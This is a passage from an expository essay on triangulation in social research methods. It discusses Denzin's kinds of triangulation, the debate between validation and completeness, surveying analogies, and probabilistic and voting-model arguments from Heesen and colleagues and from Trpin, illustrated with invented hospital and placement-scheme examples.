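Unlike Campbell and Fiske's matrix, none of Denzin's kinds of triangulation requires a researcher to measure a second trait. This omission matters in the hospital because some nurses are unhappy about everything and will complain about their pay, their manager and the food no matter who asks.

Suppose dissatisfaction with pay on the questionnaire correlates .50 with dissatisfaction with pay in the interviews, and .48 with dissatisfaction with managers in the interviews. Both methods mostly identify the same nurses as unhappy, and the researcher has little evidence that the answers about pay concern pay in particular. She could carry out all four kinds of triangulation without calculating the second correlation, and the two methods would seem to agree about pay.

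### Two theories and one set of data

Theory triangulation is the hardest kind to defend as a way of checking a finding, because two theories that fit the same data do not confirm each other. Suppose the hospital loses the most nurses from its short-staffed wards. One theory is that nurses weigh their salary against their workload, and leave when they have to do more work for the same salary. Another is that overwork exhausts them, and they leave regardless of salary. Both theories predict the finding, so it can't show which is right.

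Some probabilities make this clearer. Suppose the researcher also considers a third theory, that nurses leave because their partners find jobs in other cities. She thinks exactly one of the three theories is true, and begins by giving each a probability of 1/3. The pay and exhaustion theories each give the finding about short-staffed wards a probability of .8, while the partner theory gives it only .2. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the pay theory after the finding is

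.8/(.8 + .8 + .2) = .44

The exhaustion theory also rises to .44, and the partner theory falls to .11. The first two theories are more probable than before, but they are still equally probable, so the researcher has no reason to prefer one to the other.

She can still learn something by using both theories. If she had considered only pay, she might have taken the finding as proof of the pay theory and stopped there. With two theories, she can look for a case where they predict different results. For example, the hospital could raise salaries on a short-staffed ward without hiring anyone. If the pay theory is right, fewer nurses should leave, but if the exhaustion theory is right, the higher salaries should make little difference. This test is a converging operation in Garner's sense, and any confirmation would come from its result.

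Two theories can also support the same practical advice. Both predict that hiring more nurses for the short-staffed wards will reduce departures, since each nurse would do less work for the same salary. The hospital could hire them before anyone knows which theory is true. But a drop in departures would not show which one is true, because both theories predicted it.

Researchers find theory triangulation difficult in practice. GCU suggests preparing a separate screening questionnaire and set of interview questions for each theory, and warns that people who feel pressure from their institution may give answers too short to be useful. A nurse who still works at the hospital might well give such answers.

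The qualitative researchers Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba made a more basic objection in 1985. They called theory triangulation "epistemologically unsound and empirically empty" because, they argued, what counts as a fact already depends on a theory. Denzin replies in his 2015 encyclopedia entry *Triangulation* that theory triangulation asks researchers only to be aware that they could interpret the subject in several ways, and does not require the facts to be consistent with two or more theories. This is sensible advice, but it makes theory triangulation much less demanding, because a researcher can be aware of many interpretations without testing any of them, and no result would show that she had failed.

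### Combining everything

Multiple triangulation, which sounds like the most thorough option, quickly produces a large number of combinations. If two researchers study leavers and stayers on three wards, using interviews and staffing records, they have 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations of researcher, group, ward and method before they apply any theory.

If two researchers divide a study so that one conducts all the interviews and the other reads all the records, they can't tell whether a difference in their conclusions comes from the methods or from themselves. Campbell and Fiske's matrix avoids a similar confusion by pairing every trait with every method. Denzin's definition of multiple triangulation requires only that a study combine several observers, theories, data sources and methods, so a study can qualify even if its disagreements are impossible to interpret.

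Denzin discusses four practical problems with such studies: finding a common subject for all the methods, reconciling findings that differ, finding a problem that is really new, and working with limited time and money. He considers the last the least serious because he expects committed researchers to persist even in difficult circumstances, which seems optimistic for a study with 24 combinations.

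The problem of a common subject is closest to Campbell's concerns. Interviews show the reasons nurses give for leaving, while staffing records show the conditions under which they leave. Denzin thinks a clear research question solves this problem. It helps, but two methods can address the same question and still measure different things. For example, a nurse may sincerely believe she left for better pay when she would have stayed under a different manager.

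### How Denzin changed his mind

Denzin changed his mind about the purpose of triangulation much more than he changed his list of four kinds. In 1970, he wanted to help sociology become "a mature science of human interaction", and he expected multiple methods to let sociologists overcome the personal biases that come with using only one. This is close to Campbell's aim. But he also believed that different methods reveal different features of reality, and if they do, there is less reason to expect their results to match. So from the start, his 1970 book treated triangulation as a way both to check findings and to see more of the subject.

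He revised the book in 1978, and GCU takes its list from that edition. During the 1980s, critics including David Silverman objected to the idea that several methods can converge on a single truth. A third edition followed in 1989, and Denzin later cited it in connection with the view that accounts of research should include contradictions. Denzin's *The research act* (2009) is a reprint with a 1970 copyright, but its date could easily lead a reader to mistake its views for his later ones.

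By then, many researchers were combining qualitative and quantitative work in what was called mixed methods. In *Moments, Mixed Methods, and Paradigm Dialogs* (2010), Denzin looked back over fifty years of calls for triangulation and asked how the field had reached that point. His 2012 article *Triangulation 2.0* connected mixed methods with an interpretive methodology, which treats research as making sense of people's experience.

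Denzin sets out this interpretive version most plainly in the 2015 entry, where he writes that "objective reality can never be captured" and that people know a thing only through its representations. On this view, triangulation is "an alternative to validation". The researcher is part of what she interprets, and different methods give her different pictures that she should not expect to fit together. Denzin even rejects the argument that using more than one observer makes observations more reliable, since no two people observe something in exactly the same way. He still wants several observers, because each can add a perspective.

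In the hospital, a researcher who followed this version would describe how nurses talk about pay to their employer and about their managers to a stranger, and what leaving means to them in each conversation. She would not try to find out whether the questionnaire or the outsider's interviews gave the true reason for leaving. She might well learn something that a table of correlations would not show, for instance that nurses talk about pay because it is the one complaint they can make without accusing anybody.

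Denzin also discusses other images for this kind of work. The sociologist Laurel Richardson prefers a crystal to a triangle because a crystal has many sides and refracts light in different directions. Paula Saukko, who writes about research in cultural studies, objects that the similar image of a prism leaves too little room for history and social context.

In this version, disagreement between methods is no longer a failure, but an account can still fail in other ways. Denzin takes three alternative kinds of validity from Saukko. Dialogic validity depends on how well an account captures the point of view of the people in it, so nurses could read the researcher's description and object that she had misunderstood them. Deconstructive validity concerns an account's hidden politics and the oppositions it takes for granted, such as a contrast between caring nurses and greedy ones. Contextual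 validity concerns how an account is grounded in material and historical conditions. If the researcher writes that nurses are leaving because the hospital cut their pay, and the payroll shows that it did not, her account should fail this test. Applying this test means checking one source against another, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary validation.

Denzin's late view is also open to L. J. Russell's objection to Bridgman's rule. If each method in the hospital gives a different picture of a different part of reality, the researcher can't treat agreement between interviews and records as support for her conclusion, because disagreement would not have counted against it. Denzin could accept this, since he wants understanding rather than confirmation. But he also claims that combining methods adds credibility and rigour to a study, and he needs some other reason to think so.

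## Triangulation for completeness instead of validation

Many researchers who doubted that agreement between methods proves anything argued for combining methods for completeness, because several methods show more of a subject than one does. The older purpose, validation, is to find out whether a result is true. In a study of why nurses leave a hospital, interviews could describe what a bad shift is like, and staffing records could show how often bad shifts happen. Neither source can be used to check the other, but a researcher would learn more from both than from either alone.

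In 1993 the nursing researchers Bonnie Breitmayer, Lioness Ayres and Kathleen Knafl distinguished the same two purposes, which they called confirmation and completeness, in connection with their research on families with a chronically ill child. If both parents in such a family separately said that the child misses his medicine twice a week, each account would support the other. If the mother talked about the medicine and the father about its cost, the researcher would have a fuller description but no confirmation of either part.

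Other writers wanted completeness to replace validation. Kelle (2001) reports in *Sociological Explanations between Micro and Macro* that in 1998 the German methodologist Uwe Flick described triangulation as less a strategy for validating results than an alternative to validation, a phrase Denzin also used. In *Mantras and Myths*, Flick (2016) still recommended a "systematic triangulation of perspectives" as a framework for a more critical kind of mixed-methods research.

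### Four objections to validation

The British sociologists Nigel and Jane Fielding set out much of the case against validation in 1986. They warned that a researcher who compares results from different methods may wrongly assume "a common epistemic framework among data sources", and so treat the results as answers to one question when they answer two. Mathison, in *Why Triangulate?*, agrees that two methods can disagree because one is biased, but thinks they may also concern "different domains of knowing". For example, a teacher's description of how she teaches fractions shows what she intends, while an observation of her lesson shows what she manages with thirty children in the room, so the two accounts can differ and both be right.

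Many pairs of methods capture different aspects of a subject, and Campbell and Fiske allowed for this when they said that a trait may not be a single thing. But a researcher has to show that her own methods do so, because some pairs measure the same thing. For example, a teacher's estimate of how long she teaches mathematics and an observer's stopwatch both measure the number of minutes she spends teaching it.

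David Silverman, another British sociologist, objected in the 1980s that people produce their accounts for a particular setting, and that what they say or do in one setting does not simply correct what they say or do in another. Bryman's example is a structured interview and a focus group, whose results may differ because people express private views in the interview and more public ones in the group. A young man might tell an interviewer that he dislikes drinking and tell a group of his friends the opposite. A researcher who picks one answer as the true one could miss that the man says different things to different people.

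However, she knows this about him only because she compared the two methods. The setting also does not always change the result. Bryman cites a 1997 British study by Hughes and colleagues of young people and "designer drinks", in which interviews and focus groups both showed a clear pattern of age differences in attitudes. Silverman's objection still holds for research into how people talk, but it is much weaker when their talk concerns something outside the setting, such as how many drinks the young man had on Saturday.

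The sociologist Norman Blaikie made a more philosophical objection in 1991. He argued that methods belong to research traditions with different assumptions about what exists and how anyone can know it, so researchers cannot use results from one tradition to correct results from another. For example, a survey researcher may assume that an attitude is a fairly stable property of a person, while someone who analyses conversations may assume that people create attitudes as they talk, which leaves nothing stable for a survey to measure. Blaikie objected much less to combining methods within one tradition.

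If the two assumptions really are incompatible, as Blaikie objects, the results cannot be parts of one fuller picture either, because that picture would contain an attitude that both does and does not exist outside conversation. *Triangulation and Integration* (Moran-Ellis, Alexander and colleagues, 2006) describes a compromise from Sale and colleagues (2002), who accept that the assumptions are incompatible but think that a complex subject contains some phenomena that suit each tradition. This avoids the contradiction, but only by giving the methods separate things to study. Kelle reports a better reply, that methods are not tied to one philosophy. Someone who analyses conversations can count how often people change their minds, and a survey researcher can accept that the wording of a question affects the answer. Blaikie's objection therefore fails as a general case against validation, though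 it applies to researchers who do hold incompatible assumptions about what they are measuring.

The remaining objection is that methods can share a bias. Moran-Ellis and colleagues credit Fielding and Fielding with pointing out that similar flaws can amplify and hide error, and say that earlier advocates of triangulation ignored this possibility. That is unfair to Campbell, who designed multiple operationism to deal with shared bias.

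Fielding and Fielding also wrote that using several methods "can actually increase the chance of error." Taken literally, this is true only in some cases. By the formula for shared flaws, the average of two equally accurate measures never has more error variance than one of them alone, even if their flaws are identical. (A much worse second measure can do harm. If its errors are unrelated to those of the first and have more than three times the variance, the simple average is less accurate than the first measure alone.)

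The greater danger is overconfidence. Suppose that estimates from one method have a standard error, or typical error, of 10 points. The average of estimates from two methods with exactly the same flaw still has a standard error of 10, but a researcher who thinks their flaws are unrelated will calculate 10/√2, or 7.1. Her 95 per cent confidence interval will extend 13.9 points either side of her estimate but contain the truth only about 83 per cent of the time. With four such methods, the interval will shrink to 9.8 points either side and contain the truth about 67 per cent of the time.

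This objection still holds, but it is not a reason to prefer completeness to validation, because two methods with similar biases will bias both parts of the fuller picture they produce.

### What a surveyor's triangle checks

Critics of validation also point out that a surveyor's triangle does not check anything. In the geometry that Kelle describes, a surveyor measures a baseline from A to B and, at each end, the angle between the baseline and her line of sight to a distant point C. The distance from A to C is

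AC = AB × sin b / sin(180° − a − b)

where a is the angle at A and b is the angle at B. If the baseline is 1,000 metres and both angles are 60°, C is 1,000 metres from A. If she misreads the angle at B as 62°, the formula gives 1,041 metres. Nothing in her figures shows the mistake, because angles of 60° and 62° also make a perfectly good triangle. Kelle concludes that the other measurements cannot correct a wrong one, and that a single wrong measurement makes the whole triangle false.

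The two sightings supply different information, since the first shows only that C lies somewhere along a line and the second shows where on that line it is. This looks more like completeness than validation, but Kelle goes further and argues that a single angle gives the surveyor no distance to C at all, rather than part of it. He thinks some sociological explanations similarly need both statistics about large groups and evidence about how individuals make decisions. In the hospital, records might show that short-staffed wards lose more nurses, but this explains little until someone finds out how short staffing affects a nurse's decision to leave. Kelle considers this a useful model for some sociological research, but not for every combination of methods.

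Surveyors do check their work, though, by taking extra measurements. The surveyor could sight C from a third known point, and if all three sightings are correct, the lines will meet in one place. She could also walk to C and measure the angle there. If it is 60°, her three angles add up to 182° instead of 180°, so she knows that one of them is wrong, but not yet which one.

The same is true of surveys that measure only distances. 3H Consulting's advice on such surveys gives the example of four points with five measured distances between them. If one distance is slightly too long, the measurements still form triangles of a slightly different shape, so the surveyor needs to measure the sixth distance as a check. Large national surveys used a similar method. According to a history of mapping from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, after Carl Friedrich Gauss published his method of handling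 errors in 1809, surveyors measured a second baseline, called the base of verification. They compared its measured length with the length calculated from the first baseline through the network of triangles, then used the difference to estimate the errors and spread them across the network. Mapping as Process' *Triangulation ... it's not just "doing things with triangles"* distinguishes this careful kind of survey from older calculations that merely used triangles.

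Even a third bearing may not reveal an error that all the bearings share. If a navigator takes compass bearings on three landmarks and draws each as a line on her chart, her ship should be where the lines cross. If the compass is always wrong by the same angle, the lines usually don't all meet at one point, which reveals the error. But if the ship and all three landmarks lie on one circle, the lines still meet at one point, in the wrong place.

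In surveying, two sightings can fix a position, which corresponds to using triangulation for completeness, and a third can check that position, which corresponds to using it for validation. The comparison therefore does not settle the argument for either side. Campbell's case for using several methods never depended on the geometry.

### The merger and the archive

The organisational researcher Todd Jick wanted triangulation to serve both purposes. In a 1979 article on the effects of a merger on employees, he placed uses of triangulation on a scale of increasing complexity, from reliability checks, through convergent validation, to "holistic" description, in which each method reveals something the others would miss.

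Jick used surveys, interviews and unobtrusive measures to study how anxious employees were about the merger. One unobtrusive measure was visits to an archive where employees could read about the merger, since worried people might be expected to look for information. Contrary to his expectation, the employees who were most anxious according to the survey visited the archive least.

Jick treated the mismatch between archive visits and anxiety as a discovery about how people get their information. He explained that the less educated employees, who were among the most anxious, relied more on what colleagues told them than on written documents. A researcher interested only in validation might have discarded archive visits as a bad measure of anxiety.

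This may well be right, but Jick fitted the explanation to the mismatch after he had seen it. If the most anxious employees had visited most often, he could have kept his original idea that worried people look for information. He could explain either result, so the one he got could not test either explanation. Other explanations also fit, for example that anxious people may avoid reading about something that frightens them.

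These two explanations predict different results when the researcher compares employees with similar levels of education. The table gives invented figures that would support Jick.

| | Anxious employees who visited | Calm employees who visited |
|---|---|---|
| More educated | 12 of 20 (60%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| Less educated | 8 of 80 (10%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| All | 20 of 100 (20%) | 41 of 100 (41%) |

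Overall, anxious employees are only half as likely as calm ones to visit the archive. Within each group, however, they are more likely to visit than calm employees. The overall figures are misleading because most anxious employees belong to the group that seldom uses the archive. If anxious people were avoiding bad news, they would also visit less than calm people within each group, and that result would have counted against Jick's explanation.

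Even without such a test, the mismatch could be valuable because it gave Jick an idea about communication that he would not have had from the survey alone. But he needed further evidence to know whether the idea was true.

### When results disagree

In 1988, Mathison quoted Jick's summary that triangulation is supposed to "exploit the assets and neutralize, rather than compound, the liabilities" of each method. She found this puzzling because nobody had explained why the biases of different methods should cancel out. They do not always cancel out. If teachers overstate the length of their lessons by ten minutes on a questionnaire, and also teach for ten minutes longer when someone is watching, the average of the two figures is ten minutes too high. Campbell, however, required only that the biases differ, not that they cancel out.

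Mathison had evaluated a large project to improve mathematics teaching in American schools. She found that different sources of data could converge, be inconsistent or contradict each other, and gave an example of each. She thought inconsistency was probably more common than convergence.

The project aimed partly to increase the time teachers spent on mathematics. At the end of the year, teachers reported an average of 48 minutes a day, and the lessons that evaluators observed averaged 45 minutes. Mathison had suspected that teachers would repeat the district's 30-minute guideline when asked, and that they would lengthen lessons when observed. The reported average was well above the guideline, which makes the first suspicion unlikely. She took the agreement between the two averages as a sign that her second suspicion was unfounded too. But a teacher who wants to please the evaluators may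 both exaggerate on the questionnaire and teach for longer when they visit, so the agreement is weaker evidence against it. Mathison could have learned more from a source that did not depend on the teachers' wish to please, such as the dates in pupils' exercise books.

Mathison's example of inconsistency concerns cards with short mathematics activities, which primary teachers could use in the gaps between lessons. Teachers reported using the cards extensively, but evaluators saw only 14 activities in more than 200 observations. Mathison trusted both sources because they had agreed on other matters, and she concluded that teachers liked the idea but had difficulty putting it into practice. Alternatively, teachers may have used the cards when nobody was observing, since an evaluator who comes to watch a lesson could easily miss the gap before it. If so, an evaluator who stayed all day would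 see many more activities, whereas Mathison's explanation predicts that the evaluator would still see few.

The contradiction came from an evaluation of a curriculum in grades seven to nine. Seventh-grade teachers reported covering one lesson a day, while ninth-grade teachers reported one every two days. Yet ninth-grade classes covered more of the course, with a median of 12 of the 13 chapters. The median was 11 in eighth grade, and seventh-grade classes got about halfway through the 11th chapter. Mathison noted that the younger classes had abler students, many of whom would go on to college-preparatory courses. She suggested that their teachers spent more time on quizzes and enrichment to make sure students had mastered the material, while teachers of the weaker ninth-grade classes worried less about mastery and moved on.

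We can estimate how much time this explanation has to account for. Suppose that every chapter has the same number of lessons and the school year is the same length in each grade. In the time a class takes to cover 12 chapters at one lesson every two days, it could cover 24 at one lesson a day. Seventh-grade classes covered only 10.5 chapters, so at one lesson a day they needed at most 10.5/24 of the year, or 44 per cent, for lessons. They must have spent at least 56 per cent of their days on quizzes, enrichment and other things. The evaluators could have checked a few teachers' diaries to see whether classes did this. If they did not, at least one of the reported figures was probably wrong.

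Mathison mainly concludes that researchers have to construct an explanation whatever the outcome, using their data, their knowledge of the project and their general knowledge of how schools work. She is right that agreement needs explaining too, as the lesson times show, but she is less clear about how to judge an explanation. She suggests good data, plausibility, coherence, room for contrary evidence and "perhaps predictive ability". Prediction should carry more weight than this, since Jick's explanation of the archive visits was already plausible and coherent without it.

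### Separating the purposes

Greene, Caracelli and Graham (1989), in *Toward a Conceptual Framework for Mixed-Method Evaluation Designs*, tried to reduce the confusion by asking what evaluators wanted from a second method. They listed purposes from the theoretical literature, then refined the list by analysing 57 evaluations that combined qualitative and quantitative methods. The table applies their five purposes to the hospital.

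| Purpose | Why the researcher adds a method | In the hospital study |
|---|---|---|
| Triangulation | To check a result | She compares the reasons nurses gave the hospital with those they give an outsider |
| Complementarity | To describe another side of the same subject | She asks nurses who left over pay how they had been managing on it |
| Development | To improve the other method | She uses early interviews to write better survey questions |
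| Initiation | To find contradictions and new ideas | She looks for nurses who complain about pay but stay |
| Expansion | To study another part of the subject | She surveys nurses who leave and observes how the hospital trains their replacements |

In this list, triangulation means only validation, and complementarity is closest to the purpose of completeness. A later BetterEvaluation note on purposes describes the difference as one between more defensible and more comprehensive understanding. Greene and colleagues found that evaluations commonly claimed to triangulate but did not use a suitable design. Relatively few combined their qualitative and quantitative data during analysis.

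Moran-Ellis and colleagues distinguish how researchers combine methods from what they can then claim about the results. A researcher who uses interviews to improve a survey has combined two methods, but she has not found out whether the survey's results are true. Giving the methods equal weight and using them to answer one question, which Moran-Ellis and colleagues call integration, does not by itself justify any particular claim about the results either.

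In *Troubles with Triangulation* (2008), the British sociologist Martyn Hammersley separated four meanings of triangulation: checking validity, seeking complementary information, Cicourel's indefinite triangulation, and a dialogue between different ways of understanding the world. Defenders of completeness often shift between complementary information and dialogue, even though they differ in what they assume. A researcher seeking complementary information assumes that there is one subject, which she can describe more or less fully. In a dialogue, she can put several interpretations side by side without reconciling them or deciding whether they form a single account, but then she has no basis for calling the result more complete.

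Because "triangulation" has so many meanings, Bryman sees good reasons to reserve it for checks on validity. Fielding and Schreier (2001), in *Introduction*, also think the word has too many meanings, and find it safer to say "convergence" or "confirmation" when researchers want to compare results as a check. Either rule would help readers know what a study claims. Fielding and Schreier also report that many researchers now prefer completeness, partly because people in applied fields often can't spare so much effort to find the same thing twice.

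### Why completeness still needs accuracy

A fuller description is an improvement only if the added parts are accurate. In the hospital, a researcher could follow up the questionnaire's result about pay with interviews about how hard it is to live on a nurse's salary. The interviews would make the account more detailed, but if most of the nurses had left because of their managers, it would still give the wrong reason.

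Adding parts to a description also creates more opportunities for error. Suppose each part has an independent 80 per cent chance of being accurate. A description with two parts then has a 64 per cent chance of being entirely accurate. With five parts the chance is 33 per cent, and with ten it is 11 per cent. The longer description may still be more useful, since it probably also contains more true parts, but the researcher will not know which parts to trust unless she checks them.

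Nigel Fielding accepts much of this. He and Schreier repeat the 1986 argument that combining methods can add range and depth without adding accuracy. But they say it would be "perverse" for researchers to be indifferent to accuracy, even in exploratory work. In their view, researchers can reject absolute truth and still keep truth as a standard. They value triangulation mainly because it makes researchers more sceptical about their own data.

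Kelle shows that a researcher who wants only completeness can be forced back to validation by her results. The table gives his reasoning.

| What the results do | Under the validation purpose | Under the completeness purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | They support each other | The second method adds nothing |
| Describe different things | Neither checks the other | They give a fuller picture |
| Contradict each other | At least one is wrong | At least one is wrong |

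Parts of one picture can differ but cannot contradict each other. If two results do contradict each other, the researcher has to ask which is wrong, and she is then using one method to check another, whatever her original purpose was. She could avoid this by deciding in advance that no two results can contradict each other, but then, as with Denzin's late view, their agreement would not support her account either.

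Fielding and Schreier discuss a case of this kind from Kelle's article, about a state job placement scheme in the former East Germany. Official statistics suggested that the scheme was working well. Interviews showed that some workers had found jobs through their own contacts, after which the employer reported a vacancy and the worker promptly, but only nominally, filled it. A researcher could include both in a full account, as the official perspective and the workers' perspective. But anyone who wants to know whether the scheme found people jobs still has to decide how much to trust the statistics.

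The interviews alone cannot settle this, because they may have reached only a few people who cheated. Fielding and Schreier therefore suggest a third study, an independent survey asking workers how they first heard about the job they took. If most heard about it from a friend, the statistics counted jobs the scheme had not found. If most saw it on a card at the placement office, the cheating was real but uncommon, and the statistics were roughly right.

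## When agreement between methods makes a claim more probable

Suppose a researcher thinks there is an even chance that the official statistics exaggerated the placement scheme's success, so that claim starts with a probability of .5. She interviews some workers. If the claim is true, she expects the interviews to support it with probability .8. They might also support it if it is false, because people like to say they found their own jobs, and she gives this a probability of .3. By Bayes' rule, interviews that support the claim raise its probability to

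(.5 × .8)/(.5 × .8 + .5 × .3) = .73

She then surveys a different group of workers. Suppose the survey has the same two probabilities as the interviews, and that its errors are unrelated to theirs. Both methods will support a true claim with probability .8 × .8 = .64 and a false one with probability .3 × .3 = .09. If both support the claim, its probability is .64/(.64 + .09), or .88. If only one does, the probability is .43.

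However, people who want credit for finding their own jobs may claim it in both a survey and an interview. The table compares unrelated errors with two kinds of overlap. In all three cases, each method alone supports a true claim with probability .8 and a false one with probability .3.

| How the survey relates to the interviews | Both support a true claim | Both support a false claim | Probability of the claim if both support it |
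|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | .64 | .09 | .88 |
| Some shared errors | .70 | .20 | .78 |
| Always the same result | .80 | .30 | .73 |

In the second row, shared errors more than double false agreement, from .09 to .20, but raise true agreement by only about a tenth. In the last row, the survey adds nothing to the interviews.

The validation purpose can therefore be stated as a claim about probability, and the claim is correct if the second method is informative and its errors do not overlap too much with those of the first. To use this calculation, researchers need to know how often each method is wrong, which they usually don't know.

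### Du Bois and the incomes of the Seventh Ward

In *Vindicating Methodological Triangulation*, Heesen, Bright and Zucker (2019) argue that combining methods is worthwhile even for someone who has no idea which to trust. They take their example from the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois, perhaps the first scholar to advocate methodological triangulation.

In 1896 Du Bois began a study of Black residents of Philadelphia, most of it in the city's Seventh Ward. According to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Philadelphia Negro (The)*, he used archives, descriptive statistics and questionnaires on subjects such as work, health and education. He also estimated each family's income, which was difficult because few families kept accounts and many did not know what they earned in a year. He based each estimate on at least three of four kinds of information: what the family said it earned, its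 members' occupations, the time they lost from work, and the family's apparent circumstances, including its rent and whether it took lodgers.

Du Bois thought that social research was so prone to error that careful researchers should be diffident about their results. He hoped that using several methods "may perhaps have corrected to some extent the errors of each", but he did not explain why it should. Heesen and colleagues try to explain why. They use "Du Boisian diffidence" for the position of a researcher who does not know which of the available methods, if any, to trust.

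They interpret Du Bois's procedure as a vote in which the family's own statement had extra weight, which simplifies what he did. He wrote that stevedores generally earned 20 cents an hour, but that few if any made $600 a year, because they lost so much time between ships and in winter. (At that rate, $600 would take 3,000 hours, or about 58 hours a week all year.) Occupation gives the wage and lost time gives the hours. Estimating income requires both, just as a surveyor's triangle requires two angles, so they can't confirm each other. The appearance of the home is a better example of a check, since Du Bois used it to catch mistaken or dishonest statements.

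### A vote among methods

Heesen and colleagues argue against "methodological purists", who think that a researcher should choose the right method for a question and keep to it. Some purists agree with Blaikie that different methods rest on incompatible assumptions. Others worry that a researcher who uses several methods at once will do all of them badly. Many probably just think their own method is better. A purist can also point out that someone who has worked out that 2 + 2 = 4 learns nothing from the agreement of a person who answers "4" to every sum.

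In the model, each method gives one of several possible answers to a question, and exactly one answer is correct. The purist believes the answer from a single method. The triangulator takes the most common answer among separate teams' results, choosing at random to break ties. She does no research of her own, which deals with the worry about overwork. The model assumes that the methods' errors are independent.

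Suppose there are four possible income brackets for a household and three methods. Each method gives the correct bracket with probability 1/3 and each of the wrong ones with probability 2/9. The purist is right 1/3 of the time. The triangulator is right in these cases:

- all three methods are correct: 1/27
- exactly two are correct: 6/27
- one is correct, the other two give different wrong answers, and she guesses correctly among the three: 8/27 × 1/3 = 8/81

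These add up to 29/81, or .36. This is a small gain, but Heesen and colleagues prove that three or more equally good methods always produce some gain, provided each is more likely to give the correct answer than any particular wrong one. As the number of methods grows, the triangulator's chance of being right approaches certainty.

Heesen and colleagues then make an assumption more favorable to purists: one method is always right and all the others are guesswork. A purist who knows which method is good will always be right and has no reason to triangulate. A diffident purist doesn't know, and has to pick one. Heesen and colleagues think social scientists often pick more or less at random, since they tend to use the methods of the school that trained them. With three methods and four possible answers, the diffident purist is right half the time (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/4), while the triangulator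 is right 9/16 of the time. If the good method is right only 1/3 of the time, the triangulator's advantage shrinks to 41/144 against 40/144. It never disappears as long as there are at least three methods and the good one is right more often than chance.

Real methods usually fall somewhere between these cases. As an illustration with invented figures, take a question with two possible answers and three independent methods that are right with probability .9, .6 and .6. A researcher who chooses one at random will be right .70 of the time. The majority is right with probability

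(.9 × .6 × .6) + 2(.9 × .6 × .4) + (.1 × .6 × .6) = .79

and the best method alone is right .90 of the time. Taking a vote is better than picking blindly, but worse than knowing which method to use. A researcher with good evidence that payroll records are more accurate than people's memories should not give them equal votes.

This comparison measures how often a strategy succeeds overall, including when the methods disagree. Validation concerns the cases where they agree, and the illustration is more favourable in those cases. All three methods give the same answer about a third of the time, and that answer is correct with probability .324/(.324 + .016), or .95, which is higher than for the best method alone. When the methods split two to one, the majority is correct with probability only .71. So a researcher who knows which method is best can still learn something from the other two, as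 long as she doesn't let them override it.

Heesen and colleagues assume that no method does worse than guesswork. They argue that a worse method would be useful, because a researcher could rule out the answers it favoured. But she could do so only if she knew the method was misleading, and a diffident researcher doesn't know this. If the two weaker methods in the illustration are right only .3 of the time, the majority is right .47 of the time, slightly less often than a method chosen at random (.50). Methods could easily be this misleading on a sensitive subject, such as drinking in a dry town.

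### When the methods make the same mistakes

The philosopher Robert Hudson objected in 2014 that probabilistic arguments for triangulation depend on the methods being independent and reliable. Heesen and colleagues show that such an argument can work even if most of the methods are unreliable, but theirs still requires the methods' errors to be independent. They leave it to later work to determine how much correlation between errors would undo the advantage of triangulation.

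It doesn't take much in their own example. Suppose again that one method is always right and the other two guess among four answers, but that the second guesser sometimes copies the first. When it does, the two either guess correctly together, with probability 1/4, or outvote the method that is right. If c is the probability of copying, the triangulator is right with probability

c × 1/4 + (1 − c) × 9/16

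This falls to 1/2, the diffident purist's result, when c is 1/5. If the second guesser copies more often than that, picking a method at random is better. In the illustration with probabilities of .9, .6 and .6, the majority's advantage is more robust. One of the weaker methods would have to copy the other nearly half the time before the majority lost its advantage over a random choice.

Methods can also share errors without anybody copying. The voting model descends from a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It shows that if voters choose between two answers independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the probability that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), voters may not be independent even if they don't influence each other. They may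 have heard the same witnesses, learned the same concepts or sat in the same hot room, and any of these can lead them to the same mistake.

Condorcet concluded that a majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, call this seemingly unrealistic, and it fails when everyone relies on the same evidence and that evidence may be misleading. Suppose several research teams analyse the same placement records, which are misleading with probability .1. Each team is right with probability .8 if the records are sound and .2 if they are misleading, so a single team will be right with probability .74. With a very large number of teams, the majority will almost always be right when the records are sound and almost always wrong when they are misleading, so its chance of being right approaches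 but never exceeds .90. The teams need a different source of evidence to do better.

Heesen and colleagues suggest that if two methods almost always give the same answer, we should count them as one. This would prevent near-copies from being counted twice, but it could also discard good evidence. If two independent methods are each right 95 per cent of the time on a question with two possible answers, they will agree about 90 per cent of the time because both are accurate, and their shared answer will be right in more than 99 per cent of those cases. Before merging two methods, a researcher needs to know whether they tend to make the same errors, which she can check only on questions where she has another way of knowing the answer.

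### When the methods answer different questions

Heesen and colleagues say that the methods need to share only the assumption that they address the same question. This is a demanding requirement, since methods often measure different aspects of a subject. For instance, sociologists measure economic position by a person's social class, occupational status, own earnings or total family income. A woman who earns little but is married to a surgeon may score high on three of these and low on her own earnings. It would be reasonable to conclude that she is well off, but if the researcher wants to know how she would manage after a divorce, her earnings may be the best evidence, and going by the majority of the measures would discard them.

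A method that addresses a different question is just as likely to give a particular result whether the claim is true or false. Suppose the survey asked workers whether the placement office had been polite, which has nothing to do with whether the statistics were exaggerated. If 60 per cent of workers would say yes in either case, the probability of the claim stays at .73, as it was after the interviews, and the researcher has one piece of evidence about the statistics and one about politeness.

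Liron and Nissan-Rozen (2024), in *Triangulation, incommensurability, and conditionalization*, defend triangulation in a harder case, where the methods rely on incommensurable theories, which a researcher cannot compare in common terms. They use a nonstandard version of Bayesian reasoning. The standard Bayesian calculation requires the researcher to judge how probable each method's result would be if the same claim were true, which is difficult if the two theories disagree about what the claim means.

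### Guessing when the methods disagree

In *Against methodological gambling*, the main reply to Heesen and colleagues, Trpin (2021) agrees that researchers should triangulate but objects to choosing an answer at random when several answers tie for most common.

He imagines three methods of judging whether someone's health is good, average or poor: the person's own assessment, a count of chronic illnesses, and measurements such as blood pressure. One method is always right and the other two are guesswork. The two guesses can combine in nine equally likely ways. In five of them the correct answer is the most common, in two the guesses agree on a wrong answer, and in two all three methods differ. A triangulator who accepts the most common answer, and picks one at random when all three differ, is right 17/27 of the time. Someone who relies on one randomly chosen method is right 15/27 of the time.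 The triangulator would also be right 15/27 of the time if she gave no answer when all three differ, so in this example her whole advantage comes from picking at random in those cases.

Trpin proposes that she draw no conclusion when there is a tie. To compare the strategies, we can use his starting values: 1 for a true conclusion, −1 for a false one and 0 for no conclusion.
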